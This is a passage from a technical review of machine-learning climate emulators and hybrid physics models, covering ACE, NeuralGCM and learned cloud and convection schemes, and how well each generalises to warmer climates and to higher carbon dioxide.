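Ai2's solution depends on a physics-based model that can simulate any combination of conditions. Nobody can vary carbon dioxide in the real atmosphere every 30 days, so an emulator trained on ERA5 needs another source of information about its effects. *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (Mahesh, Collins and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect of carbon dioxide from physics and uses the emulator for everything else.

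The researchers used an early version of ACE that was trained on output from a physics-based model, EAMv2, in which the climate of about 2010 repeated every year. This version of ACE had no input for carbon dioxide. At each six-hour step, a standard radiation program calculated how much faster or slower the air would heat with more carbon dioxide, and the researchers added the resulting temperature change to the emulator's temperatures.

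The test was how rainfall changed over the first month. The lower atmosphere loses heat by radiation and regains most of it when water vapour condenses into rain. Extra carbon dioxide reduces the heat loss, so less condensation is needed to balance it, and global rainfall drops until the ocean has had time to warm. In an idealised version of the test, heating the lower atmosphere by 0.1 K a day, similar to the effect of quadrupling carbon dioxide, leaves a surplus of about 8.4 watts per square metre. Reduced evaporation and rain offset around 81% of that surplus, which implies that rainfall drops by about 0.23 mm a day, or 8% of the global average.

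The standard ACE got this response wrong. It predicts the rain in each place using information from the whole globe, and the extra heating is almost the same everywhere. Weather causes much larger temperature changes in the training data, but these never happen everywhere at once, so the network had no examples of a uniform change.

Mahesh and colleagues therefore redesigned the network to predict rain from the air directly above each place and its eight neighbouring grid cells. Trained on the same data, the new network matched EAMv2's changes in global rain and evaporation at carbon dioxide levels from half to eight times the 2010 level. It matched regional changes less closely, and rain over land increased more in EAMv2 than in the network.

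The method needs no simulations of a warmer climate, but it covers much less of the problem than the random runs. It runs for one month, holds the ocean fixed and ignores the effect of clouds on the extra heating. It is also much slower than the emulator alone, because the two radiation calculations take 16 seconds per step on an ordinary processor, while the emulator takes 0.35 seconds on a graphics processor.

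The two approaches could complement each other. Both groups found that a network can miss a simple physical response even when its training data contain the physics, and that changing the design or the data can fix this. Mahesh and colleagues recommend passing a perfect-model test before using an emulator trained on reanalysis to study climate change. ACE's history supports this, since its emulators looked accurate until tests varied carbon dioxide and ocean warming separately.

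### Whether emulators have a climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the global warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. It depends on the heat trapped by the doubling, $F_{2\times}$, and on $\lambda$, which measures how fast the planet's energy balance changes as it warms:

$$\Delta T = -\frac{F_{2\times}}{\lambda}$$

If $F_{2\times}$ is 4 watts per square metre and $\lambda$ is −1.3, the world warms by about 3.1 K. If the clouds respond differently and $\lambda$ is −1.0, it warms by 4 K.

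In his November 2026 post, Schmidt wrote that today's emulators "don't have a climate sensitivity to CO2" and are not yet real climate models. The claim about sensitivity is true of the emulators in AIMIP, which have no carbon dioxide input, but taken literally it is not true of ACE2-SOM or ACE2S-SHiELD+. When carbon dioxide doubles in either emulator, the slab ocean warms until the climate settles, and in ACE2S-SHiELD+ this happens at a realistic speed.

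Schmidt's statement is closer to the truth on what emulators can tell us about the Earth's climate sensitivity. ACE2S-SHiELD+ reproduces the sensitivity of SHiELD with a slab ocean and fixed ice. If SHiELD's clouds give the wrong $\lambda$, the emulator will have the same error, so its agreement with SHiELD is not independent evidence that either is right. Clark and colleagues leave open whether an emulator could be more accurate than physics-based models on the observed climate and still respond plausibly to carbon dioxide.

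A slab ocean also can't show how fast the world will warm, because the real ocean carries heat into its depths. Some emulators include a full ocean. SamudrACE joins ACE2 to Samudra, a learned ocean model that reaches the sea floor. Beucler and colleagues report that it was trained on 200 years of output from the physics-based model CM4. *Stochastic Emulation of a Fully Coupled Preindustrial E3SMv3 Simulation* (2026) describes a similar emulator of a different physics-based model. Both emulators were trained on a pre-industrial climate with constant carbon dioxide, so Schmidt's description fits them.

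Beucler and colleagues say the next task is to vary carbon dioxide in such coupled emulators. They hope to reproduce the standard warming experiments after training on a few hundred years of simulation. Clark and colleagues do not yet know whether the learned ocean and sea ice models will need training data as varied as the atmosphere's, or whether accurate flows of heat and water from the air above will be enough.

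## NeuralGCM, a physical model with a learned component

Ai2 improved its emulators by training them on more varied simulations. Google instead built physical equations into its hybrid model, NeuralGCM. In the tests with warmer oceans, NeuralGCM was among the models closest to the physics-based reference, but it is unclear from this result how much the equations contributed.

### One step of the model

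Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, describe versions with grid cells 2.8°, 1.4° and 0.7° wide (about 310, 155 and 78 km at the equator) and 32 levels. Each step adds two contributions to the state of the atmosphere:

$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \Delta t\,\big[\,D(x_t) + N_\theta(x_t, c_t)\,\big]$$

The solver $D$, which modellers call the dynamical core, solves the equations for the motion of air on a rotating planet and carries heat, water vapour and cloud water along with the wind. The neural network $N_\theta$ supplies the effect of everything else, including radiation, clouds, rain, turbulence and any motion smaller than a grid cell. The outside conditions $c_t$ are sunlight, sea surface temperature and sea ice.

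The network works on one vertical column of air at a time. It receives the column's wind, temperature and moisture, and how steeply these vary towards the neighbouring columns, and outputs the rate at which each should change at every level. It uses the same parameters for every column, and the solver handles the transport between columns. On the coarsest grid the solver takes 12-minute steps. The program updates the network's contribution only about every 30 minutes, because running the network takes about 1.5 times as much computation as a solver step.

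Other learned components convert ERA5 data to the solver's levels and back. They also adjust the starting state so the forecast doesn't begin with a burst of spurious waves.

In the later version of NeuralGCM that predicts rain, the network also receives a short list of learned numbers for each grid point, which represent fixed local features such as small hills. The network could use these numbers to memorise places. If NeuralGCM was one of the unnamed hybrids that failed the mirror tests, they may be part of the reason.

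### Training through the solver

Developers of earlier hybrid models usually trained the network separately, on examples of small-scale effects, and then inserted it into a physics-based model. The combined model often drifted or broke down because the network's training had not included the effects of its own errors.

Kochkov and colleagues trained the network inside the running model. The program makes a forecast, compares it with ERA5 and adjusts the network to reduce the error. To do this it has to work out how a small change to the network at an early step would have affected the forecast many steps later. If $M_\theta$ stands for one complete step of the model and the forecast takes $n$ steps, the chain rule gives

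$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\theta} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_n}\,\frac{\partial x_n}{\partial x_k}\,\frac{\partial M_\theta(x_{k-1})}{\partial \theta}$$

The middle factor describes how the winds and pressure forces carry a change at step $k$ through to the end of the forecast. Calculating it requires differentiating the solver, which most physics-based models can't do, so Google wrote a new solver in JAX, a software library that computes derivatives automatically. With 12-minute steps, a three-day forecast is a chain of 360 steps.

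Training started with six-hour forecasts, because an untrained network is useless beyond that, and lengthened them to three days for single forecasts and five days for ensembles. To limit blurring, the error measure for single forecasts ignored fine detail at longer lead times and penalised forecasts with too little detail overall. The ensemble version ran two forecasts, $x$ and $x'$, for each actual outcome $y$ and minimised

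$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|x-y| + |x'-y|\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}|x-x'|$$

The second term rewards forecasts that differ from each other, so the network gains nothing by always predicting the average.

### What should carry over to a warmer climate

The solver's equations hold in any climate. One consequence is the thermal wind relation, which ties the change of wind with height to the contrast in temperature between north and south:

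$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial \ln p} = \frac{R}{f}\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial y}$$

Here $u$ is the eastward wind, $p$ the pressure, $R$ the gas constant of air, $f$ the effect of the Earth's rotation, $T$ the temperature and $y$ the distance north. In the middle latitudes, if the north-south temperature contrast across 2,000 km increases by 1 K throughout the layer from 500 hPa up to 250 hPa, the wind at the top of that layer strengthens by about 1 m/s. A fully learned model has to learn this relation from data and may violate it in unfamiliar conditions.

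NeuralGCM's neural network learned from recent decades how much cloud forms, when rain falls and how much heat the air radiates, so it may not be accurate in a warmer climate. Carbon dioxide is not one of its inputs, so its radiation reflects roughly the average concentration of the training years, whatever concentration a user wants to simulate. Some of what it learned in warm regions may transfer to cooler regions as they heat up, but the warmest tropical air columns would have no precedent in the training data.

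Training on short forecasts also does little to correct slow errors. If the network's clouds let in 1 watt per square metre too much, the air would warm by less than 0.03 K in three days, even though the extra energy is a quarter of what a doubling of carbon dioxide traps. Kochkov and colleagues acknowledge that learning cloud feedbacks will probably need a different kind of training.

### The original tests

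In forecasts for 2020, the 0.7° version of NeuralGCM and GraphCast had the lowest errors over the first one to three days. NeuralGCM's ensemble version, on the 1.4° grid, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for almost all variables, heights and lead times up to 15 days, with each system scored against its own reference data.

Kochkov and colleagues then tested whether forecasts from NeuralGCM and GraphCast got worse in the years after their training data ended. For versions trained on data up to 2017, GraphCast's errors had grown by a few percent by 2022, while NeuralGCM's had hardly changed. A coarser NeuralGCM trained only on data up to 2000 kept its skill at forecasting large-scale pressure patterns over the following 21 years, but its four-day forecasts of temperature and humidity became noticeably worse.

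Long runs were less reliable. Of 37 40-year simulations using observed ocean conditions, 22 finished without breaking down. The completed runs tracked the warming in ERA5, and their average temperatures about 1.5 km up were closer to ERA5 than those of any of the 22 physics-based models in the comparison. This result is weaker than it looks because NeuralGCM was trained on ERA5.

The team also ran 34-year uniform warming tests from eight starting dates at each warming level. Six runs finished at 1 K, six at 2 K and four at 4 K. At 1 K and 2 K, the model reproduced the extra warming high in the tropical atmosphere and near the poles, as well as the shift of the southern jet stream, but its tropical wind changes had the opposite sign to those of the physics-based model CESM. At 4 K, the pattern was very different, and Kochkov and colleagues judged it unrealistic.

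In NeuralGCM, air temperature adjusted to the imposed 4 K warming as quickly as in a physics-based model over the first 40 days, but all the warmed runs then drifted. In the 1 K run, the drift reached about 0.25 K after 34 years. Kochkov and colleagues do not expect NeuralGCM to extrapolate beyond its training conditions. They expect it to need a physical radiation scheme and training on simulations of warmer climates.

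### Rain from the water budget

The original model could not separate rain from evaporation, because its network only changed the total water in a column. Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2024), in *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations*, added a second, smaller network that predicts rain $P$. Evaporation $E$ then follows from the water budget:

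$$E = P + \frac{p_s}{g}\int_0^1 S_q\, d\sigma$$

$S_q$ is the rate at which the main network adds water at each level, $p_s$ is the surface pressure, $g$ is gravity and $\sigma$ is pressure as a fraction of its surface value. If the main network removes 4 mm of water a day from a column and the rain network predicts 6 mm of rain a day, then 2 mm a day must have evaporated.

The team trained the 2.8° model on satellite estimates of rain for 2001 to 2018 and on ERA5 for the other variables. The two sources disagree about water, so the team cut the weight on humidity by a factor of 100. The model forecast daily rain better than ECMWF's ensemble at all lead times up to 15 days. In 20-year runs, its average rainfall error was 0.45 mm a day, compared with 0.74 mm for 37 physics-based models.

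The model also simulated rainfall on each year's wettest day well. Its error over land was 38% to 54% smaller than in three physics-based models, and its worldwide error was only 25% larger than the difference between two observational data sets. It still produced too little of the heaviest tropical rain. The rainfall figures are averages over cells about 300 km wide, which are far too coarse to represent a flood in a single town.

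Yuval and colleagues used 732 simulations, each covering 22 years, to estimate how extreme rain responds to temperature. The wettest day became 4.2% wetter per kelvin, slightly below the 5% to 10% in earlier estimates from observations. This figure describes the recent climate and does not isolate the effect of warming, because the ocean temperatures included natural variations such as El Niño.

Predicting rain and calculating evaporation as the remainder caused some artefacts, such as patchy evaporation and too much rain at certain hours of the day. An alternative version that predicted evaporation and derived rain avoided these faults but sometimes produced negative rain. The 2026 models in AIMIP also derive rain, and Henn and colleagues explain that whenever it would be negative, the program adjusts evaporation to balance the water budget. AIMIP required these models to train on ERA5's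 rain, so they lost the advantage of satellite data.

### What kept the model stable

All 37 of the 20-year runs finished, as did 731 of the 732 longer ones. Part of the improvement came from holding the global average surface pressure constant. This pressure measures the total mass of the atmosphere and should hardly change, but it drifted in the original model, and some breakdowns were related to that drift. The pressure drifted similarly when the team ran the solver over realistic mountains without any neural network, so the physical half of the model was at least partly responsible.

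The team also let the network adjust local surface pressure and removed random noise from the starting state. Networks that differed only in their random starting numbers still varied greatly in stability, so Yuval and colleagues trained several and kept the most stable one. That version still broke down on some processors. It is useful for large ensembles near today's climate. For example, *Subseasonal Predictability and Atmospheric Dynamics of the 2025 Los Angeles Wildfires* (2026) used it to run 1,000 simulations of the two months around the fires.

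### A second look at warmer oceans

In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) tested the rain version under uniform warming, with several runs of each test because a single run can mislead. The table compares the rain version with seven physics-based models. All figures are per kelvin of ocean warming.

| Test | Warming of the air near the surface | Increase in global rain |
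|---|---|---|
| Physics-based models, ocean 4 K warmer | 1.05 K | 3.4% |
| NeuralGCM, 36 years, 2 K | 0.97 K | 4.2% |
| NeuralGCM, 36 years, 4 K | 0.75 K | 4.1% |
| NeuralGCM, 1 year, 2 K | 0.94 K | 3.8% |
| NeuralGCM, 1 year, 4 K | 0.89 K | 3.7% |

NeuralGCM's rainfall stays close to that of physics-based models throughout, but its warming falls short as the ocean gets hotter. In 36-year runs with the ocean 4 K warmer, the air warmed by 3.0 K instead of 4.2 K. Chen and colleagues point to the model's lack of land feedbacks, but that effect would have to be very large. If the air over the sea had warmed by the full 4 K, the air over land could have warmed by only about half a degree. The shortfall is larger in the 36-year runs than in the one-year runs. This may be the drift that Kochkov and colleagues saw, although the one-year runs also used smoother ocean temperatures.

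NeuralGCM did worse on winds. In the physics-based models, the jet streams moved towards the poles by about 0.4° of latitude per kelvin in both hemispheres. NeuralGCM's northern jet did not shift significantly, and its southern jet moved towards the equator instead, by 0.64° per kelvin. The tropical overturning circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, also failed to weaken.

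The model again cooled the tropical stratosphere when only the ocean had warmed. Chen and colleagues traced most of this cooling to air above the equator rising faster, since air cools as it rises and expands. The solver calculates that motion, but the motion depends on heating supplied by the network. The solver's equations keep winds and temperatures consistent with each other even when the heating is wrong. Training had also constrained the stratosphere at only four levels.

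### How much credit the solver deserves

The best evidence that the solver helps is that NeuralGCM preserved the link between wind and temperature in Zhang and Merlis's 2 K test, while the fully learned models did not. The solver should also help NeuralGCM simulate the extra warming over land, which depends partly on winds high above the surface. However, Zhang and Merlis acknowledge that differences in training could explain part of NeuralGCM's advantage.

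The results of different NeuralGCM versions support that caution. All of them contain the same kind of solver, but the AIMIP versions came fairly close to the physics-based reference over an ocean 4 K warmer, unlike the original and the rain version. A solver is also not strictly necessary. DLESyM, which has none, matched the reference about as well in AIMIP, with the caveat about its land inputs, and Ai2's emulators warmed the land properly after training on more varied simulations.

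Comparisons with observed trends are less informative. Rucker and colleagues were surprised that ACE2 reproduced near-surface temperature trends better than NeuralGCM, since only NeuralGCM has a solver. But ACE2 may have done better because of its carbon dioxide shortcut.

NeuralGCM also differs from competing models in ways unrelated to the solver. It has 32 or more vertical levels, compared with eight in ACE2, and it was trained on forecasts of several days rather than single six-hour steps. Its network takes input from one atmospheric column at a time, while ACE2's uses the whole globe. This last difference alone could matter, since Mahesh and colleagues corrected an emulator's rain response by restricting its rain network to nearby air, without adding a solver.

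A controlled comparison would change one of these things at a time. Two versions would keep the solver, and two would replace it with a learned component that moves air and moisture between columns. In each pair, one version would use a column network and the other a global one. All four would share the same data, levels, grid and forecast lengths. The researchers would need to train several networks of each kind and count the runs that break down, because stability depends so much on chance.

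The best way to test how NeuralGCM handles warming would be a perfect-model test, in which it is trained on a simulation of today's climate and scored on runs with warmer oceans. Holding carbon dioxide constant in the training simulation would also help explain the false stratospheric cooling. If the cooling disappeared, the network had probably learned it from the historical record.

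## Learned cloud and convection schemes inside climate models

NeuralGCM's developers wrote a new solver and trained a network inside it, but most builders of hybrid models keep an existing climate model and replace one or more of its parameterisations with a network trained separately. They usually start with clouds or convection, the rise of warm, moist air in showers and thunderstorms. Work on these hybrid models produced some of the earliest clear evidence that learned schemes can fail in a warmer climate, and one of the best remedies.

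### Why clouds matter so much

*Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine, 2018) points out that clouds can be a few hundred metres across, while the cells of a climate model are around 50 to 100 km wide. A parameterisation therefore has to estimate how much cloud a cell holds, how much rain falls and how much heat the rising air carries.

Small errors in that estimate have large effects. Clouds reflect roughly 50 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over the globe. If they reflected 1% less for each degree of warming, the planet would absorb an extra 0.5 watts per square metre per degree. A $\lambda$ of −1.3 would become −0.8, and the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide would rise from 3.1 K to 5 K. This is why Quanta Magazine's *Climate Physicists Face the Ghosts in Their Machines* (2026) singles out clouds as the factor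 that makes future warming hard to predict.

A finer grid would remove much of the guesswork, but century-long simulations would require too much computation. Going from 100 km cells to 4 km cells multiplies the number of columns by 625 and requires time steps about 25 times shorter, so the computation grows roughly 16,000-fold.

### Learning from a short, fine simulation

Researchers can afford a fine simulation of a few weeks or a year, train a network on it, and use the network in a long, coarse simulation. For each coarse column of air they record the average state $X$ and the rate $S$ at which small-scale processes heated and moistened it. The network $N_\theta$ learns to predict one from the other by minimising

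$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| N_\theta(X_i) - S_i \right|^2$$

The network's offline skill is its accuracy on held-out examples of this kind. Its coupled skill is how well the whole climate model works once the network supplies $S$ at every step.

Rasp and colleagues trained a neural network on output from a climate model that runs a small cloud simulation, eight columns each 4 km wide, inside every coarse grid cell. The simulated planet had no land, and its sea temperature depended only on latitude. One simulated year gave about 140 million training examples. The network replaced both the cloud simulation and the radiation scheme and ran about 20 times faster than they did.

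The coupled model ran stably for five years and, in an extra test, for 50. It reproduced the single band of heavy rain near the equator and the most extreme rainfall. The same coarse model with conventional parameterisations produced two bands of rain, a common error in climate models, and too few rainfall extremes.

### The failures of 2018

Rasp and colleagues then warmed the sea by up to 4 K in steps of 1 K. The network failed in the much warmer climates. With 4 K of warming, the heating in the equatorial rain band blurred, unrealistic patterns appeared in the lowest layers of air, and temperatures were badly wrong, especially in the stratosphere.

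A regional change in ocean temperature caused much smaller errors. When the researchers warmed one side of the planet's ocean by up to 3 K and cooled the other, air temperatures below the stratosphere stayed within 1 K of the correct values. Winds keep the upper air at similar temperatures across the tropics, so most of the air probably stayed within the training range. Emulators later also handled warm patches better than a uniformly warmer ocean.

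O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018), in *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection*, trained their scheme on the output of a conventional convection parameterisation, so they knew the right answer in every climate. They used a random forest, a set of decision trees that sort each input into a group of similar training examples and return the group's average. An average of examples that conserve energy also conserves energy, which helped keep the coupled model stable. But because it returns averages, a random forest cannot extrapolate beyond the range of its training examples.

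The warm climate in this study was 6.5 K warmer than the control climate, a bigger jump than in the study by Rasp and colleagues. A random forest trained only on the control climate had no skill at predicting convective heating in the warm climate within about 25° of the equator, which covers 42% of the globe. In the coupled model, the errors spread to other latitudes, and the changes in tropical rainfall were wrong and much too large.

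### Why cooling is easier than warming

A forest trained only on the warm climate simulated both that climate and the cooler control climate well. This worked because conditions at each latitude move towards the poles as the climate warms, so the warm climate contains examples of nearly everything in the control climate, at higher latitudes. O'Gorman and Dwyer confirmed this by training a forest only on the parts of the warm climate more than 25° from the equator. It still predicted convection in the tropics of the control climate.

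The control climate has no equivalent of the warm climate's tropics, because nowhere in it is hotter than its equator. Tropical temperatures also vary much less than those at high latitudes, so warming soon takes them out of the training range.

Rasp and colleagues found a limit to this advantage. Their network, trained at 4 K of warming, handled the equator of the original climate but failed at the poles, where the air was colder than any in its training data. This is probably because the network also replaced the radiation scheme, which matters at the poles, while O'Gorman and Dwyer's scheme replaced only convection, which matters little there.

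Both studies found that training on the two climates together solved the problem. Rasp and colleagues' network, trained on half a year of each, also worked at the temperatures in between. *Stable machine-learning parameterization of subgrid processes for climate modeling* (2020) argues that this is practical because a fairly short fine-resolution simulation of a warmer climate provides enough data. Schemes that learn from observations cannot be trained this way.

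### Inputs that barely change with warming

In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) looked for a way to train a network in only one climate. They transformed the inputs so that the network would receive nearly the same range of values in any climate.

Humidity shows why this helps. Saturated air has a water vapour pressure of about 35.5 hPa at 300 K and 45 hPa at 304 K, an increase of about 27%. Suppose the hottest air in the training data is at 300 K. Air at 304 K and 80% relative humidity has a vapour pressure of 36 hPa, which is higher than any value in training. But a relative humidity of 80% is ordinary, because relative humidity stays between 0 and 100% in any climate, apart from slight supersaturation.

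Beucler and colleagues therefore replaced the amount of vapour in the air with relative humidity. They also replaced temperature with the buoyancy of a parcel of air lifted from near the surface, which is roughly

$$B(p) \approx g\,\frac{T_{\text{parcel}}(p) - T(p)}{T(p)}$$

where $T(p)$ is the temperature of the surrounding air at pressure $p$. Warming raises both temperatures, so their difference changes much less than either. This difference also drives convection.

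The last change concerned the heat that evaporation carries up from the surface, $H_e$. They divided it by the amount of extra vapour the air near the surface could hold:

$$\tilde{H}_e = \frac{H_e}{L\,\left(q_{\text{sat}} - q\right)}$$

Here $L$ is the heat of evaporation, $q$ is the humidity near the surface and $q_{\text{sat}}$ is its value at saturation. What remains depends mainly on the wind, which changes little with warming.

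The tests were harder than those of Rasp and colleagues. The networks trained on a planet without land that was 4 K colder than the reference climate, then predicted heating and moistening on one 4 K warmer than the reference, a difference of 8 K. The table gives mean squared errors in (W/m²)², and the last row is for a network trained on the target climate itself.

| Scheme trained on the cold planet without land | Same climate | 8 K warmer | Same cold, with continents |
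|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, original inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |
| Network, original inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Network, rewritten inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |
| Network, rewritten inputs, extra measures against overfitting | 198 | 483 | 224 |
| *Network trained on the target climate, original inputs* | *172* | *362* | *116* |

With the original inputs, the network's error in the warm climate was six times that of a network trained in that climate. With rewritten inputs, its error was 17% larger than that network's. Most of the improvement came from using relative humidity. The simple linear regression also did better in the warm climate than the original network, because a flexible formula can go further wrong where no data constrain it.

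The same experiments confirm that it is easier for a network to generalize to a colder climate than to a warmer one. A network with the original inputs that was trained on the warm planet had an error of 386 on the cold planet, just over twice that of a network trained on the cold planet.

Continents remained a problem, as even the best network trained on the landless planet had about twice the error of one trained on a planet with land. The correction for evaporation works poorly over land, where dry soil and plants limit how much water enters the air. The schemes also did not predict changes in cloud water or ice, and their inputs included no greenhouse gas other than water vapour. All the tests were offline, so they do not show how the network would behave inside a climate model.

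Shuchang Liu and Paul O'Gorman propose a newer method in *CERA* (2025) and compare it with these inputs in a test with 4 K of warming. They note that practical uses could involve much less warming, such as training on recent decades and simulating the next few. Beucler and colleagues report that the network of Rasp and colleagues already generalised well to climates 1 to 2 K warmer, so the remedies matter most for long projections and the hottest extremes.

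### Measuring how far conditions have moved

A test on one or two warmer climates cannot show how errors grow as conditions change. *No Epoch Like the Present*, a May 2026 study from the University of Oxford, used the seasons to get many tests from a single simulation. It used the ClimSim data set, which covers ten years of an unchanging climate, simulated with small cloud models inside each coarse cell. A 2024 open competition for learned schemes also used ClimSim and received more than 690 final entries.

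The Oxford team divided the data into four seasons and four latitude bands, 0–20° and 30–60° in each hemisphere. They trained seven network designs, including the five best from the competition, three times on each of the 16 combinations of season and band. They then tested each of the 336 networks on the other three seasons in its band, for a total of 1,008 tests.

To measure how different two seasons are, the team used the energy distance:

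$$D = 2\,\mathbb{E}|X - Y| - \mathbb{E}|X - X'| - \mathbb{E}|Y - Y'|$$

$X$ and $X'$ are random samples from one season, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are random samples from the other. The formula compares the average gap between the seasons with the average gap within each, so two identical seasons have a distance of zero. If one season has only the values 0 and 2, equally often, and the other has only 1 and 3, equally often, the average gap between them is 1.5 and the average gap within each is 1, so $D = 2 \times 1.5 - 1 - 1 = 1$.

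Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so the team divided each network's error by the error of a network trained on the test season itself. A ratio above 1 shows how much training on a different season increased the error.

Errors grew only loosely with distance from the training data, partly because the distance weights every input equally, while each output depends on only a few. For example, networks trained on winter or summer predicted surface radiation better in spring than in autumn, although spring was further from their training data overall. Some networks trained on autumn even predicted changes in summer clouds better than networks trained on summer did, because autumn includes most summer conditions.

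To test whether seasons are a good substitute for climate change, the team trained 200 small networks to predict monthly rain in ERA5. In three of the four regions, designs that did well across seasons also tended to do well when trained on 1979 to 1988 and tested on 2019 to 2025. Seasonal tests can therefore help to rank designs. But the seasons in today's tropics include nothing like the tropics of a much warmer world, where the 2018 schemes failed.

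The study also suggests a remedy similar to rewriting the inputs. For radiation reaching the surface, a physical formula with only 38 adjustable numbers lost the least accuracy when applied to other seasons, but it was the least accurate in the season it was fitted to. The team then trained separate networks for clear and cloudy skies, giving each only the relevant inputs. These lost less accuracy across seasons than the other networks and were much more accurate than the formula in the season they were trained on.

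### Accurate alone, unstable together

The Oxford tests were also offline, and good offline skill does not guarantee a stable climate model. As in the early hybrid models, the network's errors can build up once it is coupled. For example, if the network makes a small disturbance 0.1% larger at every half-hour step, the error is too small to notice offline, but in the coupled model the disturbance grows about 120-fold in 100 days.

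In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to replace the cloud microphysics scheme in ICON, a physics-based climate model. This scheme describes how droplets, ice, rain and snow form and change. They trained the network on 12 days of a global simulation with 5 km cells and ran it in a version of ICON with 80 km cells.

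An earlier version performed well offline, but coupling it stably to the climate model took much more work. The team removed physically impossible examples from the training data and added examples of rapid change, though too many of these made the coupled model unstable. They also prevented the scheme from producing negative amounts of water or removing more water than a cell contained. The coupled model then ran for ten simulated years using observed sea temperatures.

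With the learned scheme, the model's climate was about as close to observations as with the conventional scheme, and its long-term errors were no smaller. One likely reason is that the 5 km simulation used to train the network had a conventional microphysics scheme, so the network could learn from more realistic air motions but not from better microphysics.

Sarauer and colleagues expect the scheme to work in other seasons and climates because microphysics depends on local temperature, pressure and humidity, and the training data cover temperatures from 180 to 320 K. This is reasonable, but data that cover the range of each variable may not cover their combinations, and a ten-year simulation with observed ocean conditions does not test the scheme in a warmer climate.

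### Falling back on conventional physics

Instead of making a network work everywhere, a model can use it only where it is likely to be accurate. Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Training Data*, did this for convection in ICON, with a network trained on ClimSim, which comes from a different climate model. The network has a second set of outputs that estimate its own error. The program ranks each estimate against those on held-out ClimSim data, from 0 for the smallest to 100 for the largest, and uses the rank $r$ to set the network's weight $w$:

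$$w = \max\left\{0,\ \min\left[1,\ 1 - \frac{r - p_0}{p_1 - p_0}\right]\right\}, \qquad S = w\,S_{\text{network}} + (1 - w)\,S_{\text{conventional}}$$

With $p_0 = 10$ and $p_1 = 60$, the model uses only the network up to the 10th percentile, an equal mix of the network and ICON's conventional scheme at the 35th, and only the conventional scheme above the 60th. The conventional scheme got the most weight in moist, unstable air, mostly in the tropics, where convection is strongest and hardest to predict.

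The average weight would have been 0.35 if ICON's air had been like the training data. It was 0.67, so the network estimated smaller errors in an unfamiliar model than on familiar data. Heuer and colleagues acknowledge that these error estimates may be too low. The estimates are learned, so they can go wrong in new conditions just as the predictions can. Heuer and colleagues suggest that a separate program might detect unfamiliar conditions more reliably.

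The first versions became unstable after one and a half to three years. Heuer and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the inputs during further training. This lowered the offline $R^2$, initially about 0.89, by up to 0.2, but the new versions ran for 20 years.

The gain in accuracy was less durable. The table gives the error in average rainfall by latitude, in mm a day.

| Convection scheme | One year | 20 years, after noise training |
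|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.491 | 0.382 |
| Network alone | 0.600 | 0.459 |
| Mixture | 0.387 | 0.380 |

Over one year the mixture's error was 21% smaller than the conventional scheme's, but over 20 years the two were almost equal. Heuer and colleagues had chosen this mixture from many candidates because it had the lowest rainfall error in that one year, so some of its one-year lead was probably luck. The mixture's average temperature bias over 20 years was still smaller, at −0.26 K compared with 0.5 K for the conventional scheme.

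In a warmer climate, the network should become less confident and the model should rely more on the conventional scheme. Heuer and colleagues regard this as a strength because it limits the damage in conditions that nobody could include in training. But they also note that the two schemes have different errors, so part of the simulated climate change could come from the switch between them. Their 20-year runs covered 1979 to 1998 and did not test this.

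### Slower than expected

In his November 2026 post, Schmidt wrote that physics-based models with learned parameterisations "remain a little thin on the ground" and are still mostly experimental. He said this was because old Fortran code is hard to connect to neural networks written in Python, and because learned components become unstable or give nonsense more often than standard ones. He thought progress was slower than expected, but invited counterexamples.

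The ICON schemes ran for 10 and 20 years, so they are counterexamples on stability, but they support Schmidt on usefulness. Neither clearly improved the simulated climate, and Heuer and colleagues' model ran about half as fast as the original, although speed was one of the attractions of the approach.

In their 2026 review, Beucler and colleagues are more optimistic, and see learned components in established models as a near-term route into the next round of CMIP. They describe CliMA, a newer climate model that keeps a physical solver and learns selected parts. Its developers test it on forecasts of about 40 days or less, and some faults appear within a week. For example, starting the model without a realistic map of sea ice caused errors near the poles that lasted beyond the first week. Such tests need little computing to find errors in the coupled model, but they don't test its response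 to warming.

The code problem may be the easier one to solve. Schmidt reports that researchers recently used AI agents to translate a complete ocean model into JAX, the library NeuralGCM's solver is written in. If an established climate model were translated the same way, researchers could train a network inside it, as Google did with its own solver.

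## Projecting emissions scenarios and past climates absent from training

The early convection schemes failed in a warm climate until their developers trained them on both warm and cool climates. Emulators of emissions scenarios use the same remedy. They can train on physics-based simulations of this century under several emissions assumptions instead of on observed weather, so a new scenario may lie between scenarios in the training data.

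These scenario emulators take emissions as input and predict the climate maps that a particular physics-based model would produce, without stepping through the weather. They are appealing because they are cheaper to run than the physics-based model. Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* that five 250-year runs of one physics-based model would cost about $325,000 in rented computing time.

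### Between the scenarios or beyond them

Most emulators use scenarios called Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, or SSPs. The last number in each name is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that human influence traps by 2100. SSP1-2.6 has deep emissions cuts, SSP2-4.5 and SSP3-7.0 are intermediate, and SSP5-8.5 is the warmest.

Predicting SSP2-4.5 from the other three scenarios is interpolation, while predicting SSP5-8.5 from the cooler ones is extrapolation. Suppose the percentage change in a region's rain is $4T - T^2$, where $T$ is global warming in kelvin. Rain is then 3% higher at both 1 K and 3 K. An emulator that draws a straight line between those points predicts a 3% increase at 2 K, where the true increase is 4%. At 5 K it also predicts a 3% increase, but rain has actually fallen by 5%.

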